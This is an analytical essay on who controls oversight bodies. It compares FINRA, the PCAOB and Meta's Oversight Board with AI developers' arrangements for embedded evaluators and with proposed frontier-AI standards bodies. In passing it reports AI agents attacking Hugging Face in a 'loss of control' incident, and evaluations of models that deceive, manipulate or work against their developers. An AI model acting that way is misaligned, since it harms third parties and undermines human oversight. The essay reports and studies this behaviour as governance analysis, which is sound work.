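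Longer service could strengthen this influence. Governors can serve two consecutive three-year terms, and the proposal would allow a third. This would let experienced public governors stay, but they would have to worry about reappointment one more time. FINRA could avoid this problem by having the SEC appoint the public governors, or by letting the public governors nominate their own successors.

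Before FINRA can make the change, the SEC must approve the new bylaws and release FINRA from the 1996 requirement on the make-up of its board and committees. FINRA has applied separately for that release. As of November 23, the proposal was still awaiting a decision, according to Bureaucracy Times.

Some of FINRA's critics don't think a public majority has made it independent. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* quotes Representative Lisa McClain, who called FINRA's arbitration system "industry-run" and introduced a bill to move its main powers to the SEC. Larry Shumbres, who runs a financial technology company, supports direct SEC oversight because he says the SEC has fewer rules. Hundreds of employees left the SEC in 2025, which raises doubts about whether it could do FINRA's job and weakens FINRA's argument that SEC oversight would make up for the loss of the public majority.

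The outcome may matter outside finance, since some people want a self-regulatory organisation for AI (Steele, 2026, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*).

### Changing the voting rule

An assessed party that can't change the members may be able to change how many of them must agree. Suppose a board of seven decides by simple majority, and each member has a 0.7 chance of supporting a necessary change and a 0.3 chance of supporting a needless one. Raising the threshold from four votes to five has these effects:

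| Board of seven | Four votes required | Five votes required |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary change, no permanent opponents | 87% | 65% |
| Necessary change, two permanent opponents | 53% | 17% |
| Needless change, no permanent opponents | 13% | 3% |

With two permanent opponents on the board, requiring one more vote cuts the chance of adopting a necessary change by more than two thirds, because everyone else must then agree. A company that persuades the board's overseers to raise the threshold gets this advantage on every later proposal, without having to argue against any of them.

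A higher threshold can still be justified. When a rule passes by four votes to three, replacing one member may reverse it, and companies may put off expensive work if they expect a reversal. A rule with five supporters can survive the loss of one. Someone who makes this argument sincerely should also want five votes to repeal a safety rule. If repeal still takes only four, the new threshold protects companies from stricter rules without protecting the public from weaker ones.

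The power to change the threshold is therefore as important as the threshold itself. NERC's voters have a say over their own procedures, whereas FINRA needs the SEC's permission to change its own. This gives people outside the industry a chance to object, though the protection depends on the SEC's willingness to resist.

### Who can cut the money

An assessed party that pays for its oversight can threaten to stop paying. The threat is weaker when payment is compulsory, and weaker still when someone else sets the amount.

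The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit public companies, is funded by compulsory fees, so neither the firms nor their clients can refuse to pay because they dislike an inspection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB and made public companies pay most of its costs through an annual fee based largely on their size. Brokers and dealers began paying too after a 2010 law extended the PCAOB's powers to their auditors. The firms it inspects pay registration and annual fees, but most of the money comes from their clients.

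The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its five members. No more than two of them may be, or ever have been, certified public accountants. Congress thus limited the profession's influence through the board's design, without relying on members to recuse themselves. This arrangement protects the PCAOB much better from auditors than from politics. A lobby that wants weaker inspections can ask the SEC to approve a smaller budget or appoint friendlier members, or ask Congress to change the law.

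FINRA also gets most of its money from the industry, mainly through fees on the firms it oversees. The NASD's history suggests that paying members can influence staff even when they can't withhold payment. The NASD adopted "customer service" as a principle throughout its work, including enforcement, and its managers asked firms to evaluate the examiners who inspected them. Such feedback can expose an incompetent examiner, but an examiner who expects to be rated by a firm also has a reason to overlook its problems. The SEC warned that too much concern about members' dissatisfaction could harm investors.

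Public funding would make an oversight body less dependent on the industry's money. On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a system for tracking orders and trades across American markets. *Letting the CAT in*, published by the National Law Review, reports that 29 exchanges and other self-regulatory organisations own the system jointly, which the SEC says has made it hard to run. Its annual operating costs had reached nearly $250 million before recent cuts, and a federal appeals court had thrown out the SEC's 2023 order on how to fund it. The SEC plans to use money from Congress to cover its own costs of running the system. The budget would then depend on Congress every year, including years when the industry's allies are in charge there.

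In 2019 Meta committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. Meta expected the money to cover about six years of work. It can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, so the board has more security than a contractor whose client can cancel at any time.

The trust protects the board only while its money lasts. As the trust runs down, the board depends more on whether Meta adds to it, as it did in 2022. The original commitment averages roughly $22 million a year. To pay that amount indefinitely, a trust earning 4 percent a year after inflation would need about $540 million, around four times what Meta first promised.

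Meta also had a large role in choosing the people. It selected the board's first co-chairs and worked with them to choose the other early members. The trustees formally appoint members and can remove them for breaking the code of conduct, but not for the decisions they make. The three funding arrangements divide control in different ways:

| Body | Who pays | Who can cut the money | Who appoints the members |
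|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Mostly public companies, by compulsory fee | The SEC or Congress | The SEC |
| FINRA | Mostly the firms it regulates | FINRA's board, through its budget | Firms elect seven governors, and the board appoints the other industry and public governors |
| Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Meta can decline to add more, but can't withdraw what it has given | The trustees, after Meta helped choose the first members |

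An assessed party can pay for all of its oversight and still have little control over it, as long as it can't change the amount it pays or choose who spends the money. Paying a larger fee gives a public company no more say over the PCAOB. By contrast, FINRA's board controls both the budget and most appointments, so a change in its majority could affect far more than the board's own votes.

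## What AI developers can block today

Meta can't take back the money it gave its Oversight Board, but the companies that build the most advanced AI models have kept much more control over the people who check their work. A developer can refuse an evaluator access, remove evidence from the evaluator's report, release a model despite the findings, or rewrite its own safety rules. Committees inside the companies and agreements with outside evaluators place some limits on these powers.

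### Committees inside the companies

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, so he helped oversee decisions he was responsible for. The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices and sent recommendations to the full board.

From that September, the committee consisted of directors other than Altman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members: the chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. OpenAI's leaders brief them on safety tests before major releases. The committee approves the framework for judging whether a model is ready and can delay a release until OpenAI deals with safety concerns.

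OpenAI's post gives the committee this authority "along with the full board", which leaves it unclear whether the four could delay a release that the other directors wanted. The post doesn't give a voting rule either. Suppose a majority of the four decides, and each member has a 0.7 chance of opposing a release that ought to wait. If the release goes ahead unless three members vote to stop it, as the phrase "authority to delay" suggests, the committee delays it 65 percent of the time. If the release needs three votes in favour, two opponents are enough to delay it, which happens 92 percent of the time. Requiring three votes in favour also delays more safe releases. If each member has a 0.3 chance of opposing a safe release, the committee delays it 35 percent of the time instead of 8 percent.

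OpenAI made stronger commitments in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed its plan to restructure. The committee would remain part of the nonprofit that controls the company, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It could order safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own framework allowed it. The committee's chair would attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. OpenAI would find these commitments harder to drop than a promise in a blog post, because state officials could object.

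It isn't publicly known whether the committee has used this power. In late 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever held back a model, citing the confidentiality of its work. If it never has, its members may be too trusting, or OpenAI's staff may fix problems before the committee sees them.

A power over releases also does little about harm a model causes during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

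Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of the board. The trust could affect a model release only indirectly, through the directors its trustees picked. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

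### The dispute over publication

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but says the tests supplement the evaluations it runs under its own safety framework. Their results could therefore inform a release decision without being a condition of it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, received unreleased models and confidential information from several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential facts could appear in the public report.

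A later exercise at OpenAI had tighter terms. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed an important finding. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more open.

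In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). By October 8 Anthropic had apparently become more flexible.

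Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

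AI developers still have considerable power over what evaluators publish. Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Much of what an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so a developer may be able to keep supporting evidence out of the published report even if it can't change the conclusions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

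On October 15 Anthropic announced three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier have more access and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public. The highest tier, which only METR has so far, comes with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

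SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish afterwards, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A probation period makes some sense, because a new evaluator could misread Anthropic's systems or accidentally reveal something dangerous. But it also gives the evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic in its first report, and Anthropic could block that report's publication anyway.

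METR's six employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

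Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The working conditions look similar, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. But bank inspectors answer to a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

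The limits on redaction look wider in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later. The report covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

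This is hard to reconcile with a right limited to a few narrow categories. The assessment may have had separate terms, since almost any detail about how Anthropic speeds up its research might interest a competitor. Either way, a right to redact anything confidential puts few limits on what a developer can remove from a report about its own research.

METR kept its main conclusions, could say whether redactions affected important findings, and published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers can't check whether it chose the right one. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the conclusions were enough to raise concern in the field and prompt calls for regulation. If Anthropic had been able to block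 the whole report, nobody outside the two organisations would have known what METR concluded.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the evaluators would get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and partly trained models, "based on what each evaluation needs".

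Those needs depend on the scope the company and the evaluator agree on. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training didn't reward models for working against OpenAI's intentions, that demanding tests don't draw out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

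Apollo can examine only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or would expose intellectual property. It can't withhold data merely because the data might make it look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That restriction may be difficult to enforce because Apollo can't easily judge whether a file it hasn't seen is a trade secret.

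METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, subject to agreed limits on access and resources. This first phase does not cover other runs. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its post, which Mother Jones quotes, that the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring.

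Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its conditions in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The team will see past test results, safety documents and a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

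OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable for people who will handle valuable secrets. But a company that chooses among qualified evaluators can also favour those who ask fewer questions, just as the operator in the earlier example picked only deferential members for a safety committee. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

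Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, which removes one source of influence that a paying client would have. However, OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace.

Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, says this looks a lot like contract work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may find and fix real problems, but anyone who wants an independent judgement of OpenAI will probably learn more from the other three.

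The publication terms differ even between evaluators at the same company:

| Evaluator | Who decides whether to publish | What the developer can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | The whole report |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Confidential information in defined categories under the October terms, though any non-public information in the November report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo | Confidential information, and some evidence from conversations with staff |
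| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Under the last restriction, Transluce can't publish a finding that an internal model deceives its testers, even though OpenAI's staff may already be using the model. The public could learn about this behaviour only after the model is released. OpenAI's decision about when to release a model therefore also affects what Transluce can publish about it.

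Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. This is a sensible way to protect secrets while making sure someone with authority sees the evidence. But the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so Transluce can't appeal to anyone unconnected with the company. Unions in the Bangladesh Accord could go to an outside tribunal when its committee deadlocked.

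### What employees can say

An evaluator reading documents can miss problems nobody wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". By her reading, only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's staff, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others. If someone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An unapproved employee therefore can't report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

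Apollo also can't publish information from an employee conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An engineer might mention, for example, that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs, it can report the gap. If Apollo can't access the logs and OpenAI won't confirm what the engineer said, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

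The rule has a fair purpose, because a single employee may be mistaken and a mistake repeated in a report would be hard to correct. A formal statement also commits the company to an account that others can check later. But one clause limits Apollo's access to evidence while another requires independent evidence, and OpenAI has considerable control over both. An evaluator with wide access to logs would need confirmation much less often.

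OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving evaluators statements about what they learn informally. It added that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

METR's October proposal asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Privacy probably matters more at a company whose employees worry about their jobs. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's recent firings show the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but the firings could make an employee careful about what she tells an evaluator in front of her employer, whether or not she accepts his account of them.

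### Secrets and safety evidence

The developers' main argument for these restrictions is that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods. Unlike redaction, such rules protect secrets without censoring a report. But few people can do this work, and a long wait between assignments would leave even fewer available.

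Security is the other reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors, while other details, such as how it trains its models, are commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf, without owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally.

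*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. This delay is easy to defend for a security flaw that others could exploit once it is published, but harder to defend for a finding that managers ignored warnings, because no repair would make that finding safer to publish. A fixed deadline would work better in both cases than a delay that lasts until the company says it is ready.

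Critics mostly accept that some secrets need protection, but they object to the developer deciding which ones. Someone familiar with past disputes told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk can be the same information a company regards as valuable intellectual property. For instance, the details of a training method may explain both why a model is so capable and why it learned to hide its mistakes. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

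Mother Jones argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what it covers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the clauses the magazine objects to appear in the evaluators' own announcements. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work that it didn't have to allow, but that the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise.

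A developer can influence a report without using its formal rights. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood to investigate. The investigation was supposed to last two days but took six, spread over three visits. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted confidential information from their report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

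They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Counting redactions may therefore understate a developer's influence, because an evaluator that expects an objection may leave a sentence out before the developer sees it.

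### Publishing a warning and stopping a release

None of the terms announced by the two companies and their evaluators lets an evaluator stop a release. METR has the right to publish a warning without approval, but this gives it no vote on whether a model is released. If METR reported that a new Claude model was too dangerous to release, Anthropic could still release it the next day, though the publicity would make that awkward and customers, employees or regulators might react.

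Developers also make many of the judgements that come before a release. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own framework, and that this required stronger safeguards. OpenAI deserves some credit for a rating that made its own work harder. But a company that defines the levels, runs the tests and assigns the rating has several chances to avoid an inconvenient result.

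Outside pressure can change a release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked the company to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the company did so in June. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. The document describes a request, not an order, so it doesn't establish that the government could have forced OpenAI to comply. But a government has more ways to penalize a company for refusing than a nonprofit that depends on the company for access.

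Transluce's closest route to a release decision is through the Safety and Security Committee, which will get its full report and can delay a model. Several things have to go right for this to work. Suppose a serious problem has a 0.7 chance of falling within the agreed scope, the evaluators have a 0.7 chance of finding it if it does, and the committee of four then votes for a delay 65 percent of the time. The chance that the problem delays the release is:

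0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.32

If the scope covered everything, the chance of a delay would rise to 46 percent with the same committee. A developer can therefore lower that chance almost as much by negotiating a narrow scope as by appointing weak committee members. The calculation also assumes that the report arrives before the release.

Giving evaluators a veto over releases would make their findings harder to ignore, but for now it might also make the evaluations worse. Developers choose their evaluators, and a veto would give them an even stronger reason to avoid demanding ones. Evaluators might also hesitate to block a product worth billions of dollars on the basis of six weeks' work and a handful of models.

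Evaluators already have reasons to be careful about the next agreement. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled its terms. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

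## Boards proposed for AI evaluation

Evaluators now work inside AI companies with the companies' permission. Since July 2026, AI executives, the Trump administration and several legislatures have proposed more permanent arrangements, from an industry standards body to state licences for evaluators. The sponsors have given much more detail about what the new bodies would test than about who would vote or what would happen if a vote failed.

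### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay proposing a US organisation to test frontier models, the most capable AI models, before release. He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, so the proposed body would assess his own company. He modelled it on FINRA, the brokerage regulator.

At first, developers would volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". This wording sets no minimum, so a developer could submit a model two days before launch and still comply. During this voluntary period, a model would go on sale unless its developer held it back. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the US market.

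Hassabis wants the board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify. He doesn't say whether companies like his own would also have seats. Kahn (2026) presumes in *A FINRA for AI?* that they would, while Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a board of independent experts. An open-source developer would also be an assessed party if its model were good enough to count as frontier. Otherwise, it may compete with the companies under review.

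The proposal doesn't specify the number of seats, a voting threshold or a conflict-of-interest rule. It also doesn't say who could overrule the board, although Hassabis expects some federal oversight. These gaps matter because the body would do more than decide which models pass. It would also choose and regularly update the benchmarks that define a frontier model, so a vote to change a benchmark threshold could subject a rival to the rules or exempt a member from them. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

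Developers would help write the early tests, so they would know a good deal about what the tests contain. This is probably unavoidable while so many of the people able to write such tests work for developers. Hassabis wants the body eventually to build its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass.

### A regulator under the SEC

Within days, news emerged that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. According to Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. People familiar with the plan said Silicon Valley and Wall Street would play a larger part in setting safety standards.

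Banks could be a useful counterweight to AI developers because they worry about AI-assisted attacks on their own systems. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public, and a bank that hoped to manage either sale would have a reason not to offend that company.

The SEC has little to do with AI, but as Kahn explains, it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Officials hadn't settled how to fund the new regulator, what it would test or what the SEC's role would be. The reports also included no details about seats, votes, conflict rules or a default outcome.

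FINRA's own record gives mixed support for using it as a model. Kahn cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which looked at the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted". FINRA labelled none, while SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has a reason to look for failures, but a new power does little to deter firms if it goes unused for a year.

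The plan's supporters could point to the public majority on FINRA's board. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warned in July that a public majority may not be enough because of the risk of "composition drift", in which public members develop conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift with them. FINRA has since asked to reverse its public majority, so anyone who proposes copying its board now has to specify which version they mean.

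The administration's plan stalled before it reached such details. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same events, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved.

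That instruction gave other large companies something close to a veto over a body that didn't exist yet. If the government waits for consensus, a company that dislikes every version of a regulator can block it by continuing to disagree.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to create an AI standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed its involvement on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body would launch in late 2026 or early 2027 without government oversight.

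The Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, and define what the companies' voluntary safety promises mean in practice. It would also set the qualifications for independent auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of The Information's report. Members of the working group disagreed about whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some thought the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lacked the resources to test thoroughly.

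The three companies don't appear to have announced the Authority's board, voting rules, funding or conflict rules. Stan notes that its enforcement powers are also missing. Without them, a developer that loses a vote could ignore the result or leave. A developer that left would lose some reputation and perhaps some customers, but it might accept that if it faced a long delay to a major product. The clothing brands in the Bangladesh Accord had less freedom because they had signed a contract that an outside tribunal could enforce, and AI developers could sign a similar one.

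The names under discussion show how hard it will be to find advisers without ties to the organizations affected. Asianet Newsable lists Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, as possible scientific advisers. Both know the subject far better than most independent candidates would. But Barnes would advise a body that decides who qualifies to do METR's work, and Christiano helps govern one of the companies the Authority would assess. Clear recusal rules could deal with much of this problem. The working group may not have approached everyone on its list, according to 李.

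Membership is also undecided. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though the Authority's standards could later apply to their models if they became capable enough. Zuckerberg wants each company to take responsibility for its own products and rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A voluntary body cannot require him to take part.

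### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies voluntarily agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to set up an internal team to check that the controls work. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they also accepted outside evaluation. Trump called the approach "self-policing".

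Each company hires its own external auditor, and a committee of its own board reviews whether the company has complied. There is no joint board. At a later meeting, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027.

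The Standard's milestones include no voting rule for these committees, no test of independence and no penalty for missing a date. A committee could also meet before it has much to review, because the companies' minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until the same date, January 31. Without waiting for Congress, the signatories could adopt the stricter rules that American law sets for audit committees.

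The four plans compare as follows:

| | Hassabis's body | Standards Authority | Regulator under the SEC | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Independent experts and open-source representatives; developers' seats unspecified | Not announced | Not reported | A committee of each company's own board |
| Votes | Not specified | Not announced | Not reported | Not reported |
| Money | Mostly from industry | Not announced | Undecided | Each company hires its own auditor |
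| Conflict rules | Not specified | Not announced | Not reported | Committee described as independent, with no test reported |
| Default outcome | Release goes ahead until testing becomes mandatory | Not announced | Not reported | The company carries on |
| Override | Federal oversight, with powers unspecified | No government oversight planned | SEC, in an undecided role | None reported |

### The sponsors' case

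Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agree on an outline for oversight. Outsiders would test frontier models before release, and a single American-led system would set standards, certify compliance and have the power to limit access to models it considers too dangerous. This would be a real concession, since someone else could restrict the companies' products.

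In June, US export controls led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request. Claims Journal reports that both companies thought the government had overreacted. A permanent body with published tests would be more predictable than such interventions. This could help safety as well as business, because a developer that knows next year's test can start building the safeguards now.

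Testing at this scale also needs a lot of computing power and expensive staff, which industry money could pay for. Kahn thinks this made the idea attractive to an administration that doesn't want to license AI models or spend taxpayers' money on testing them. He doubts that FINRA is the best template but suspects it may be the closest thing to regulation the administration will accept.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads a safety nonprofit, accepted the practical argument for starting with a voluntary system, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the system mandatory. If developers hold seats on the board that decides when testing becomes mandatory, they will be voting on their own obligations, and they can keep arguing that the tests aren't ready. A date set in law, or a decision by a separate government agency,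 would avoid this.

### The cartel objection and antitrust law

Safety advocates worry that developers will be too lenient with themselves, while smaller developers fear that the largest companies will be too strict with others. According to Le360, a Moroccan news site, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said a small group of AI companies shouldn't define the rules for everyone. 李 reports similar fears that the Authority would make it harder for competitors, particularly open-source developers, to enter the market or help write the standards.

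The same testing rule could do little for safety and also keep start-ups out of the market. If testing cost every developer $20 million, Google would hardly be affected, but a start-up might be unable to release its model. Hassabis's plan exempts models below the frontier, which protects most small companies. But a start-up would lose that exemption just as its models became good enough to compete with those of the companies that helped write the test.

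David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thought in July that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. By September he was warning of an AI cartel and telling each company to slow down on its own if it thought it should. He may have changed his mind, or he may accept shared tests but not a joint decision to slow down. Le360 considers it unlikely that a company would slow down alone, given how much investors have put into these businesses.

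Competition law is a practical obstacle. Le360 explains that even a purely private watchdog would need a law behind it, partly to protect the companies from accusations of collusion. The law professor Andrew Tuch told the site that Congress authorised FINRA's creation and that the SEC must approve its rules. If the Authority launched as planned, it would have neither congressional authorisation nor a regulator's approval of its rules.

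An open-source developer that lost customers because three rivals had declared its model unsafe could sue, as manufacturers did in the Supreme Court cases on plastic conduit and boiler parts. The Authority's decisions would be easier to defend if independent people wrote the tests, applied them equally to its founders and published their reasons.

A coordinated slowdown would be much harder to defend. Antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to release fewer products or improve them more slowly, and a good motive may not protect companies that do so. The power to coordinate a slowdown matters most to people who fear a catastrophe, but it is also the power a private board is least able to use without help from Congress.

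### Licensing evaluators by law

Legislators have mostly tried to create qualified evaluators instead of a governing board. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues summarise this law and several others. Organisations that want the title need the designation by 2028, but developers can still decline to use a designated organisation, as they can now.

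The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would remove that choice for the largest developers. An evaluator licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess them every six months to verify that they were reducing catastrophic risks. Illinois has already enacted a similar law, SB 315, which from 2028 will require large frontier developers to be audited annually by someone competent and financially independent of them.

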